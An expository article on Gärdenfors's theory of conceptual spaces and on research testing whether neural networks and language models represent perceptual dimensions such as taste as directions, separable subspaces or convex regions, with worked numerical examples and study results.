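# Conceptual spaces and separable subspaces in neural networks

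## Concepts as regions in a space of dimensions

A conceptual space is a geometric model of how a mind or a machine sorts things into kinds. Each axis stands for a quality by which people can compare things, such as weight, hue or sweetness. A thing is a point in the space, and a concept is a region of it. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, has developed the theory since about 1990. Artificial neural networks can be described in a similar way, because a network turns every input into lists of numbers, and a list of numbers is also a point in a space. Researchers have therefore asked whether trained networks organize what they have learned along meaningful dimensions, and whether they represent different attributes of a thing, such as its colour, its size or the continent it lies on, in separate parts of that space, known as separable subspaces.

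The theory began as a proposal about human and animal thought. One tradition in cognitive science models thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Another models it as a web of associations, today usually an artificial neural network, in which knowledge is stored in the strengths of many connections. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) puts a conceptual level between the two. He argues that for many purposes symbols are too coarse and connections too fine, and that neither naturally explains similarity, such as why a walnut tastes more like a hazelnut than like popcorn. A conceptual space accounts for similarity simply, by placing similar things close together. Gärdenfors treats the three levels as compatible descriptions of the same cognition at different resolutions, so a system could be a neural network at the fine level and still have a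 conceptual space at the middle one.

### Dimensions and domains

Gärdenfors calls the axes quality dimensions. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero. Pitch runs from low to high, but it has extra structure because tones an octave apart also sound alike. Some "dimensions", such as kinship, only sort things into classes. People seem to be born with a few of these dimensions and to learn others. In Jean Piaget's experiments, small children confused the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they represent the two separately only from about the age of five. Physicists added mass as distinct from weight, relying little on sensory experience. Gärdenfors also distinguishes phenomenal dimensions, which describe how things appear to a perceiver, from scientific dimensions, which instruments measure. A theory of human colour categories needs phenomenal dimensions.

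Psychologists look for such dimensions by asking people how similar various things are. They then apply multidimensional scaling, which places the things in a space with few dimensions so that the distances between them match the judgments as closely as possible.

Psychologists call dimensions integral when an object can't have a value on one without having a value on the others. For example, an object with a hue also has a brightness, and a sound with a pitch also has a loudness. Dimensions that are not integral, such as size and hue, are separable. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf (2013), in *What is a domain?*, define a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. The standard example is colour, whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness.

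Experimenters can use reaction times to test whether two dimensions are integral or separable. In the speeded classification task that Gärdenfors and Löhndorf describe, people sort things as fast as they can by one dimension, such as large against small. In the control condition, the other dimension, such as green against yellow, stays fixed. In the filtering condition, it varies independently. If people are slower in the filtering condition, they evidently cannot ignore the irrelevant dimension, and the experimenter classifies the pair as integral. In a companion test, the two dimensions vary together, so either one predicts the other. If people sort faster in this test, that is also a sign that the dimensions are integral.

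### Distance and salience

Distance works differently within a domain and between domains. Within a domain Gärdenfors uses Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. Between domains he uses city-block distance, which simply adds the differences up, as a walker must in a town with a grid of streets. Differences of 3 and 4 make a Euclidean distance of 5 and a city-block distance of 7. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, combine both in one formula for the distance between two things x and y:

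$$d(x,y)=\sum_{\delta} w_\delta \sqrt{\sum_{k\in\delta} w_k\,(x_k-y_k)^2}$$

The inner sum runs over the dimensions k of a domain δ, and the outer sum runs over the domains. The salience weights w set how much each domain, and each dimension within it, counts in the present context. Bechberger and Kühnberger require the dimension weights within each domain to sum to 1 and the domain weights to sum to the number of domains. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as $e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$, where the constant c sets the rate.

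Evidence from psychology supports the use of two metrics. When stimuli differ in both size and brightness, for instance, city-block distance fits people's similarity ratings better than Euclidean distance does. The link between integral dimensions and the Euclidean metric is partly a matter of definition, so one should be careful about calling it an experimental finding. In a reply to a critic, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors points out that a better Euclidean fit is one of the criteria psychologists use to decide that dimensions are integral.

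### Properties and concepts

In this theory, a property, which an adjective like "red" or "sweet" usually expresses, is a convex region of one domain. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. If red is convex, any shade between two shades of red is also red. A concept, which a noun like "apple" expresses, combines regions from several domains with salience weights and information about how the regions correlate. Hernández-Conde (2016) states both criteria in this form in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* before criticizing them.

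*Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (Bolt, Coecke and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example with numbers. It defines "banana" by combining a region of colour, a region of taste and a range of texture. The colour region is a patch of a colour cube. The taste region is a triangle whose corners are pure sweetness, a mixture that is three quarters bitter and a mixture that is 30 per cent sour. The texture range is 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is liquid and 1 is solid. The texture range for "beer" is 0 to 0.01.

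The convexity requirement rules out properties such as "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for green things observed before a certain time and blue things observed after it. The word has a clear meaning but picks out no convex region of any ordinary space, which fits the intuition that grue is not a natural property. As evidence for convexity, Gärdenfors cites colour words, which appear to divide the colour space into convex regions in every language, and a 1961 study of American vowels by Fairbanks and Grubb. The examples of each vowel form a convex region when plotted by two of their characteristic frequencies. Both cases concern perception and a single domain. *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*, which traces the convexity thesis back to 1990, observes that most arguments for it come from within domains. There is less support for the convexity of whole concepts such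 as "apple".

### Definitions and prototypes

The classical theory of concepts, which is older and needs no geometry, treats a concept as a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes it as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A common example is "bachelor", which is defined by the attributes human, male and unmarried. Only someone with all three attributes is a bachelor, and everyone who has them is equally a bachelor.

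Wittgenstein doubted that most concepts work like this. Football, Go and Tetris are all games, but it is hard to name anything that all games share. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch drew on Wittgenstein when she proposed that people categorize by means of prototypes. A prototype is the most typical member of a category, or the point that represents it. On this view, members of a category typically have certain attributes but don't need to have all of them. Most birds fly, for example, but a penguin is a bird even though it can't. Rosch and others also found that people judge some members to be better examples of a category than others, which is known as typicality. People recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one. We would expect this if people categorize by distance from a prototype, but not if they apply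 a definition. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) also discusses a related theory that replaces the statistical average with representative examples, or exemplars.

Typicality effects do not rule out definitions. Gärdenfors himself notes that they occur even in categories with fairly clear boundaries, such as "bird". A concept could have a sharp condition for membership and still have some members that are more typical than others. A network trained on human language could have learned the condition, the differences in typicality, or both.

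### Three fruits

An example with invented coordinates shows how prototypes and weights interact. Colour runs from 0 (green) to 10 (red), and size and sweetness also run from 0 to 10. Each is a domain with one dimension, so the general formula reduces to a weighted sum of differences. The space contains three prototypes and an unfamiliar fruit at colour 8, size 4 and sweetness 6.

| Prototype | Colour | Size | Sweetness | Distance with weights 1, 1, 1 | Distance with weights 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
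|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | 1 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 17 |
| Apple | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Strawberry | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, the distance to the apple is |8 − 6| + |4 − 6| + |6 − 6| = 4 and the distance to the strawberry is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, so the new fruit counts as an apple. Suppose the sorter is now choosing fruit for a red dye and cares mostly about colour. The weights become 2 for colour and 0.5 for each of the others, which still add up to 3. The distance to the apple is now 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 5, and the distance to the strawberry is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. The fruit now counts as a strawberry, although its coordinates and those of the prototypes are unchanged.

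The theory handles context by changing the weights of the dimensions. A larger weight in effect stretches the space along one axis, which shifts the boundaries between categories. Gärdenfors and Williams (2001), in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, mention the classic example from psychology, in which a robin is a prototypical bird but the prototypical pet bird is a canary.

### Why nearest prototypes give convex regions

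Prototypes also supply an argument for convexity. Let p and q be two prototypes in a space with Euclidean distance, and assign every point x to whichever is nearer. The point x goes to p when $\|x-p\|^2 \le \|x-q\|^2$. If one multiplies both sides out, the term $\|x\|^2$ appears on each side and cancels, which leaves

$$2\,(q-p)\cdot x \;\le\; \|q\|^2-\|p\|^2 .$$

This is a linear inequality. The points that satisfy it lie on p's side of a flat boundary halfway between the two prototypes. If two points satisfy it, so does every point on the line between them, so p's side is convex. Each additional prototype adds another such boundary, and p's region is the overlap of all its sides. An overlap of convex regions is convex, so p's region is convex. The resulting partition is a Voronoi tessellation. The argument still holds with salience weights if they are the same for every prototype, because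 they only stretch the axes.

With city-block distance, the regions around prototypes may not be convex. Put one prototype at (0, 0) and another at (8, 4). The point (1, 8) is nearer to the first prototype, at 9 against 11, and so is the point (5, 0), at 5 against 7. But their midpoint (3, 4) is nearer to the second, at 5 against 7. Gärdenfors and Williams note that the regions still have a weaker property, star-shapedness: if a point belongs to a category, so does every point between it and the prototype. The regions around the three fruits above used city-block distance, so they are only guaranteed to be star-shaped.

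Bechberger and Kühnberger raise a related objection. Under the city-block metric, the points "between" two others fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, so a convex region has to be such a box and cannot slant. The concept of a child, for example, has age and height as its two domains. Older children are taller, so the natural region is a slanting ellipse, and the smallest box around it also includes toddlers of adult height. They respond by requiring concepts to be star-shaped instead of convex, which they prefer to giving up the city-block metric, which experiments support.

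Gärdenfors instead defends convexity as an empirical prediction in his reply to Hernández-Conde, who had listed many ways in which it might fail. He says that convexity was never supposed to follow necessarily from anything, and that the many ways it could fail show how much it predicts. He adds that it does not depend on prototypes, since length and weight have none and yet "long" and "heavy" cover unbroken stretches of their scales. The reply seems fair, but a prediction about regions is testable only when somebody knows the dimensions, and Gärdenfors admits that the claim about shapes is not directly testable until he specifies the structure of the shape domain. A neural network at least has coordinates, and researchers have since measured convexity in several networks.

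### The space inside a network

A neural network computes in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its artificial neurons, called the layer's activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons thus places every input at a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. An axis of this space is a quality dimension if its neuron stands for one recognisable thing. Bau (2024) reports in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that some neurons do look like this but many do not. On the distributed representation view, every neuron helps encode many things, so one has to study the space as a whole.

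Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Much of the research on language models looks for structure in the residual stream.

The simplest structure is a direction, a single line through activation space along which some quantity is supposed to vary. For example, a toy layer with two neurons might have an activation a = (7, 1) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) of length 1. The inner product a · v = 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 measures how far a extends along v. The projection of a onto v is 5 times v, or (3, 4). Subtracting it from a leaves (4, −3), which is orthogonal (at right angles) to v.

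Orthogonality matters when we change part of an activation. If we double the part along v and leave the rest alone, the new activation is (6, 8) + (4, −3) = (10, 5). A later layer that reads along the orthogonal direction (0.8, −0.6) still gets 5. If it reads only the first neuron, it gets 10 instead of 7, because that neuron's axis is not orthogonal to v.

A subspace extends the idea to several directions. It is a flat part of activation space, such as a plane, spanned by one or more directions. If the columns of a matrix V are orthogonal directions of length 1, the projection of a onto their subspace is $VV^{\top}a$. In an example with word vectors that Otsuka describes, removing the part of the vector for "rock" that lies along the vector for "band" should leave a vector related to geology rather than music.

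Researchers often train a linear probe to find out whether an activation carries some piece of information. The probe is a small separate model that learns a vector w and a number b and predicts a label from w · a + b, where a is the activation. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. An intervention can test whether it does. The experimenter changes an activation, or its part in one subspace (as in the doubling above), lets the network finish its computation and observes the effect on the output.

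A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how this limit affects networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Bau discusses at length. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct them. When most features were active most of the time, the networks kept the important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, networks with a nonlinear step that cuts off negative values stored more features than they had dimensions.

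A network can store two features in one neuron, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. If the neuron holds 0.8, the network recovers 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, which the nonlinear step turns into zero. The scheme fails only when both features occur together, which is rare if the features are sparse. Storing features this way, on directions that overlap slightly, is called superposition. Superposition is the reason researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction represents one thing.

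Most of these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which informally holds that networks encode many high-level concepts as directions, so that moving an activation along a direction changes one concept and leaves unrelated ones alone. The best-known example is from word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, where subtracting the vector for "male" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "female" gives a vector close to "queen". Park, Choe and Veitch formalized the hypothesis in 2024, using a definition of a right angle that differs from the usual one.

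*Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, combines the psychological and computational ideas. Definitions need features, and critics of the classical theory have long asked where those features come from. Clark and colleagues assume that a trained network can supply them as separable dimensions or subspaces. Their report is mathematical and does not test this assumption.

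### Three meanings of "separable"

The word "separable" has different meanings in these literatures, and results about one are easily mistaken for results about another. Psychologists call dimensions such as size and hue separable because people can attend to them one at a time. In machine learning, two classes are linearly separable if a plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, divides the points of one from those of the other. Separable subspaces are parts of activation space, usually orthogonal, that carry different information and that an experimenter can change independently.

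None of these properties guarantees the others. Hue and brightness are integral for human perceivers, yet a network could keep them in orthogonal subspaces. A plane may separate all the cats from all the horses in some layer, even though moving an activation across it changes size, shape and diet together. Suppose that colour (red or green) lies along one axis and size (large or small) along another, so that an experimenter can change either alone. No straight line then separates the large red and small green things from the large green and small red ones. Convexity is more closely tied to linear separability, because two convex regions that do not overlap always have a flat boundary between them. The converse is false, since two classes with a flat boundary between them need not be convex.

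### Four questions

A network can satisfy one of these notions without satisfying the others, so a claim that it "has" a conceptual space, or separable subspaces, is several claims. Four questions help in assessing it.

A concept may be represented as a direction, a subspace, a convex region or a curved surface, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

Researchers may be able to recover the object from the network with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Ideally, they can find it again using new data and a different method.

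A probe might read a fruit's sweetness from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on that information. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information, and only if the intervention changes what should depend on sweetness and leaves everything else unchanged.

One can test whether the object matches a human category by comparing it with people's similarity judgments, their typicality ratings or the attributes they take to define the category. A direction may pass every other test, including steering the output reliably, and still not correspond to anything people have a word for.

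## Extracting taste, size and other perceptual dimensions from language models

Until recently, researchers building a conceptual space had to get its dimensions, and each item's position on them, from people, usually by multidimensional scaling of similarity judgments. This is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues report in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) that a set of 360 rock photographs contains 64,620 pairs, most of which received only one or two human ratings. Moullec and Douven write in *Cheaper Spaces* (2024) that many finished spaces also do not extend easily to items outside the original set.

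Rating each thing directly on known dimensions takes fewer judgments but is still laborious. For one set of taste ratings, twelve assessors trained for 55 hours in a laboratory, then spent eight months scoring 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. Most applications of conceptual spaces have therefore covered narrow domains such as colour or taste, as Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert observe in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023).

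A language model has processed text about nearly everything, so it might supply the positions with less effort. But people seldom write down what everyone can see. For example, "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana" because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2024) cites evidence that some language models' guesses about colour followed how often such phrases appear rather than human judgments, though larger models later did much better.

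### Scales in word vectors

The first attempts used embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words or longer descriptions. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, worked with GloVe, an older method that derives a vector of 300 numbers for each word from the company it keeps in some 42 billion words of web text. Distances between such vectors give only one overall similarity, whereas people can say that dolphins and alligators are alike in size and unlike in danger. To recover a single scale, Grand and colleagues drew a line between two antonyms. The size of a horse, for example, is the inner product

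$$\text{horse}\cdot(\text{large}-\text{small}).$$

They used three words for each end of a scale (large, big and huge against small, little and tiny) and averaged the nine differences between opposite words. They compared the resulting scores with ratings from 25 people for each of 52 combinations of a category and a scale, such as animals by size or sports by danger. The scores recovered human judgments across a range of categories and scales.

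The averaging mattered because the nine lines for one scale pointed in rather different directions. The typical angle between one line and the average of the other eight was 57 degrees, compared with 84.5 degrees for lines from different scales. The size direction in GloVe therefore depends a good deal on which words one picks. Using examples instead of antonyms carries a similar risk. If banana is the only example of a sweet food, the line may capture yellowness.

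Grand and colleagues chose their scales in advance, but Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2020) derived theirs from text in *Hierarchical Linear Disentanglement of Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*, building on a method from 2015. With film reviews, for example, they trained a linear classifier for each word to separate the films whose reviews contain it from the rest. If the classifier did well, the direction perpendicular to its boundary became a candidate dimension. They merged candidates that pointed in similar directions.

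Many dimensions make sense only for some things. Faithfulness to the book, for example, applies only to films adapted from one. In a space of organisations, no single plane separated the left-wing ones well from all the others. Alshaikh and colleagues therefore ran the method again within each group found in the first round, such as political organisations. Among films, this split the "gory" group into zombie films, serial-killer films and a few others.

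They tested the dimensions by predicting categories from a threshold on a single dimension. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrongly including items in a category and wrongly leaving them out. Adding the second round raised the score from 0.36 to 0.43 for film genres and from 0.37 to 0.49 for the administrative region of a building. They concluded that the linear structure of such spaces is hierarchical.

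I would not rely heavily on the film result, since randomly chosen directions also scored 0.36 there. Among hundreds of directions, one will often line up with a genre by chance. The best-performing spaces also came from multidimensional scaling applied to text, while those from Doc2Vec, a neural network for embedding documents, scored consistently lower.

### Asking a language model for a ranking

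In their 2023 study, Chatterjee, Schockaert and their co-workers at Cardiff University had large language models rank the 590 foods along the six taste dimensions and compared the results with the assessors' ratings. Taste is a hard test because people mostly use taste words for extreme cases. They often write that grapefruit is bitter, but rarely discuss whether chicken is sweeter than cheese.

The largest model was the biggest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with an estimated 175 billion parameters. The ranking was based on the probability GPT-3 gave to "sweet" after a phrase such as "apple tastes". It was compared with DeBERTa, a model from the older and much smaller BERT family. Chatterjee and colleagues had fine-tuned DeBERTa (trained it further) on about 51,000 true and false statements about the properties of things.

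DeBERTa's rankings correlated better with the human rankings than GPT-3's did for sweetness (0.69 against 0.55), saltiness (0.67 against 0.63), sourness (0.44 against 0.33) and fattiness (0.64 against 0.52). GPT-3 was slightly ahead for bitterness, where both did badly, and well ahead for umami (0.57 against 0.34). Some of GPT-3's errors were large. For sweetness, it ranked a cracker with Nutella 324th, compared with 5th in the human ranking, and cooked green cabbage 49th, compared with 512th.

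The fine-tuning data contained nothing about sweetness, saltiness, umami or fattiness, so DeBERTa did not simply memorize those answers. The data did contain statements about sourness, and removing them lowered the correlation for sourness from 0.44 to 0.35. DeBERTa also failed to rank 49 household objects by mass, with a correlation of −0.09. GPT-4 reached 0.59 on that task and judged 99 per cent of pairs correctly for height and size. However, Chatterjee and colleagues had to repair GPT-4's lists by hand because items were missing or duplicated.

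In the 2024 study, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer questions comparing two things, such as whether a banana tastes sweeter than chicken, and combined a sample of the answers into a ranking. Training on one domain largely helped with others if the training data included some perceptual or subjective dimensions. Training only on river lengths and city populations did not give the best results. A ranking is not yet a conceptual space, because it does not show how far apart two things are. The 590 foods make 173,755 pairs, and with thousands of things, comparing even a sample of the pairs takes a lot of computation.

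### Prototype embeddings

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, propose a cheaper method that gives every thing a number. They describe a prototype in words, for example "a very sweet food", and use the embedding of that description as the vector for sweetness. The score of a thing e on a dimension f is

$$\text{score}(e,f)=\operatorname{emb}(e)\cdot\operatorname{emb}(\text{prototype of } f).$$

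To embed a banana, they give the model the phrase "The description of the term 'food item banana' in one word is", take the activation at the last token and scale it to length 1. The words "food item" help distinguish an orange from the colour orange.

In this invented two-dimensional example, fine-tuning changes the vector for "a very sweet food" from (−0.28, 0.96) to (0.8, 0.6). The vectors for the foods themselves stay fixed to keep the arithmetic short, although the real method changes them too.

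| Food | Vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Banana | (1, 0) | −0.28 | 0.80 |
| Bread | (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Salted herring | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Honey's score afterwards is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The four foods make six pairs. The first vector orders two pairs correctly, honey over banana and bread over herring, and the second orders all six. The study's main measure is the share of pairs ordered correctly, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

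The real models needed fine-tuning for the same reason as the invented one. Generic descriptions such as "a very sweet food" landed in a different part of the space from the names of actual foods. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate a training set of 123 properties. For "long river" it lists seven examples, including the Nile and the Amazon, and four properties that these lack: short river, polluted river, dry river and, as a nonsensical choice, small city. If c is the average vector of the seven examples, p₀ the vector of the right description and p₁ to p₄ those of the wrong ones, training minimizes

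$$L_1=-\log\frac{e^{\,p_0\cdot c/T}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}e^{\,p_k\cdot c/T}}.$$

The loss is small when the right description lies closer to the examples than the wrong ones do. The constant T, set to 0.25, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. A second loss uses human ratings. When an item with vector a should rank above one with vector b, this loss is σ(−10(a − b) · p), where p is the prototype's vector and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The total loss is L₁ plus a quarter of the second loss. Kumar and colleagues always excluded the tested domain from the training ratings, so a model tested on taste had trained on ratings of rocks, odours and music but not of food.

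### Results by domain

On taste, the prototype method raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, from 53.5 per cent to about 72.7. The 123 properties accounted for nearly all of this gain, giving 72.4 per cent on their own, and significance tests found no consistent benefit from the second loss. The pairwise method of 2024 reached 68.6 per cent with the same model and 71.9 with Mistral-24B, its best model. GPT-4.1, which answered the pairwise questions without any fine-tuning, scored slightly below the prototype method. Each average covers some 2,000 comparisons, so the lead of less than one point over Mistral-24B could easily be chance. But the prototype method's accuracy was at least comparable, and it needs only one embedding per food.

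Accuracy in ordering pairs gives little information about distances, so Kumar and colleagues also correlated the scores with the human ratings. The correlations vary widely across dimensions.

| Domain | Correlation with human ratings (fine-tuned prototype method) |
|---|---|
| Taste | sweetness 0.75, saltiness 0.62, sourness 0.56, fattiness 0.56, umami 0.52, bitterness 0.28 |
| Rocks | lightness 0.71, density 0.55, organisation 0.39, shininess 0.36, variability of colour 0.30, grain size 0.23, roughness 0.01 |
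| Odours | pleasantness 0.49, irritability 0.27, intensity 0.24, familiarity 0.01 |
| Music | from 0.23 for wonder to 0.51 for tenderness |

GPT-4.1 had the best pairwise accuracy on rocks and music, but the prototype method with Mistral-24B did better on odours. For facts with definite values, GPT-4.1 ordered 98 per cent of pairs correctly by size and 97 per cent by height, compared with 75 and 78 per cent for the prototype method with Llama3-8B. Mass was hard for every model, and GPT-4o scored exactly 50 per cent on it.

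Many errors came from single words. The method greatly overestimated the sweetness of coffee with sugar, and it also overestimated the saltiness of radish with salt and the fattiness of broccoli with cream. It gave a track by the group Soul Position a high score for transcendence, presumably because of the word "soul". These errors suggest that the vector partly measures how strongly a description is associated with sugar or salt, which often but not always matches how the food tastes.

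The results for rocks may be weak because a name like "granite" gives models little information, even if they have the dimensions. Sanders and colleagues showed the 360 photographs, instead of names, to models that accept images and asked them to rate the similarity of every pair from 1 to 9. They applied multidimensional scaling to the ratings and rotated the resulting space to match human data. With GPT-4o, the correlation with the human dimensions was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. It was only 0.32 for red–green hue, although Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, reached 0.75.

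Sanders and colleagues also used the spaces to predict how people who had learned ten types of rock would classify 120 pictures. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted the answers better than the space built from human ratings, probably because the human ratings were sparse and noisy. Building a similarity space this way takes much less work, though human data still guided the rotation. Moullec and Douven went further by using ready-made word vectors as the similarity space, and some of these also approximated human judgments. Sanders and colleagues describe their method as a probe of the models' internal geometry, but the ratings are output, and they did not examine any activations of the models that gave them.

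### From a ranking to an axis

The prototype method uses activations, so a correct ranking shows that sweetness can be recovered from them, but not that the model has an axis for sweetness. In the invented example, the first neuron ranks banana highest and the second ranks bread highest, so neither measures sweetness, although their combination ranks all four foods correctly.

A direction that ranks items well may not be separable from others either. Suppose the vector for "a very salty food" is (−0.8, 0.6), which correctly ranks herring first and bread second. The sweetness vector also ranks the foods correctly, but the two vectors are not at right angles. Adding half of the sweetness vector to bread therefore lowers its saltiness from 0.60 to 0.46 as well as raising its sweetness from 0.60 to 1.10.

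Fine-tuning alters the network, so the geometry the method recovers may not be the original model's. Kumar and colleagues also left the model unchanged and only rotated the prototype vectors towards the foods, using a rotation learned from 5,670 descriptions. Accuracy on taste was 54.6 per cent, hardly better than with no adjustment. The 123 training properties did not include the taste dimensions under test, so the model must have acquired most of its knowledge of sweetness earlier, from ordinary text. Fine-tuning seems to have rearranged that knowledge so that a single inner product could extract it. The success of the prototype method does not establish that the original Llama3-8B has a sweetness direction, though a linear probe trained on human ratings might find one.

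The model also does not need this inner product to answer questions. Kumar and colleagues tested their method on 500 five-option questions about recipes, with requests such as a quick breakfast for a rushed school morning. Choosing the option closest to the request gave 67.6 per cent correct answers, and the method had particular trouble with negative requests such as "lactose-free". Llama3-8B answered 89.4 per cent correctly when asked directly, so it has access to information that the similarity scores lack. The Cardiff studies did not intervene on the sweetness vector, so they do not show whether the model relies on it at all.

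Their claims are mostly practical. Chatterjee and colleagues asked whether one can distil good conceptual spaces from language models, and answered yes with reservations, including that the results depend on the wording of the prompt. Kumar and colleagues conclude that embeddings "can serve as conceptual space representations", and say that one can interpret a score as a coordinate. They do not claim that a model represents sweetness as an axis when it writes about food. They expect distances in a space made of the six taste dimensions to predict people's similarity judgments better than distances between the original embeddings. They leave testing this to future work, though it would be a stronger test of a conceptual space than any ranking.

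## Testing whether concepts occupy convex regions in trained networks

According to Gärdenfors's theory, natural concepts occupy convex regions. A main argument for this, according to Balkenius and Gärdenfors's *Spaces in the Brain* (2016), is that convex categories are easier to learn. Someone who knows two members of a convex category can infer that everything between them belongs to it too. If artificial networks learn in a similar way, their classes should form convex regions, and they should learn the classes with the most convex regions best.

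Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues tested both predictions at the Technical University of Denmark (*On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, 2023). *Nature Communications* published a later version in July 2025, according to Jensen's article for the university (*Peeking inside AI brains*, 2025). The numbers below come from the 2023 preprint and may differ from the journal's.

### Two convexity scores

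A region is not convex if even one point between two of its members lies outside it, so Tětková and colleagues measured how close each region comes to being convex. They could not do this by looking for examples of other classes between two members of a class, because hardly any real example lies exactly between two others in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

The Euclidean convexity score uses artificial points instead. For a given layer and class, the researchers collect the layer's activations for all inputs that the network assigns to that class. They draw random pairs of these activations and mark 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair. They then feed each point into the rest of the network, as if the layer had produced it, and record the predicted class. If both activations come from photographs of cats and the network classifies eight of the ten points as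 cats, the pair scores 0.8. The score for the class is the average over all the pairs. This is a kind of intervention, since it shows how the later layers classify activations that lie between two members of a class.

A straight line between two activations may pass through parts of the space where the network never puts anything, for example if the activations lie on a curved surface. The graph convexity score uses routes through the data instead. The researchers link every activation in the data set to its 10 nearest neighbours. For two members of a class, they find the shortest route along these links and calculate the share of activations between the two ends that belong to the same class. If the route between two cats passes through three other cats and a dog, the pair scores 0.75. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no route scores 0.

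A horseshoe-shaped class can have a perfect graph score because the routes follow the bend, even though many straight lines between its members leave the class. Conversely, a class may consist of two separate clumps on the same side of a flat boundary. Every straight line between the clumps stays on that side, but the shortest route may run through another class or not exist. Across classes, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

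Tětková and colleagues also prove that Euclidean convexity survives any invertible affine transformation, meaning any combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing that does not flatten the space. Euclidean convexity therefore cannot be used to identify which directions are the quality dimensions, since a convex region would still be convex with other axes. Graph convexity survives only transformations that preserve distances or scale them all equally. Stretching the space along one axis, as a salience weight does, can change which activations are neighbours and therefore the score.

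### Five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues tested five networks, each pretrained without labels, in most cases by learning to predict hidden parts of the input. To find the classes in a pretrained network, they left it unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top of it. They then compared the pretrained network with a fine-tuned version, in which training on the labels had also changed the network itself.

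| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, pretrained with linear layer | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ImageNet | data2vec-base | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.13% |
| Wrist movements of 152 people | network with 21 convolutional layers | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25.05% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9.15% |
| Newsgroup posts by topic | RoBERTa-base | 20 | 60% | 68.9% | 5.13% |
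| Microscope images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 12.74% |

The last column gives the pretrained networks' graph scores after the researchers shuffled the class labels at random. With C classes, each stop on a route then has roughly one chance in C of belonging to the right class, so the baseline is about 1/C. The real scores were well above the baselines in all five domains, and fine-tuning generally raised them further. Scores from different domains are not directly comparable, because they depend on the number of classes and the amount of data.

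### The softmax objection

It may seem unsurprising that a classifier has convex regions. To turn its last activation z into probabilities, a network computes a score $a_k(z)=w_k\cdot z$ for every class k and applies the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The class with the highest score also gets the highest probability, and class k scores higher than class j wherever $(w_k-w_j)\cdot z>0$. This inequality is linear, like the one that determines which of two prototypes is nearer, so each class has a convex region for the same reason.

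The last layer therefore has a Euclidean score of 100 per cent regardless of what the network has learned. Tětková and colleagues prove this themselves, and the objection is right for that layer.

It doesn't apply to the earlier layers, because each has nonlinear steps after it, and a deep network can in principle produce regions of any shape, including regions in several pieces. In the pretrained network for wrist movements, the Euclidean score was already about 80 per cent at the first of the five stages measured and rose to the inevitable 100. In the pretrained RoBERTa, the score rose steeply only in the second half of the network.

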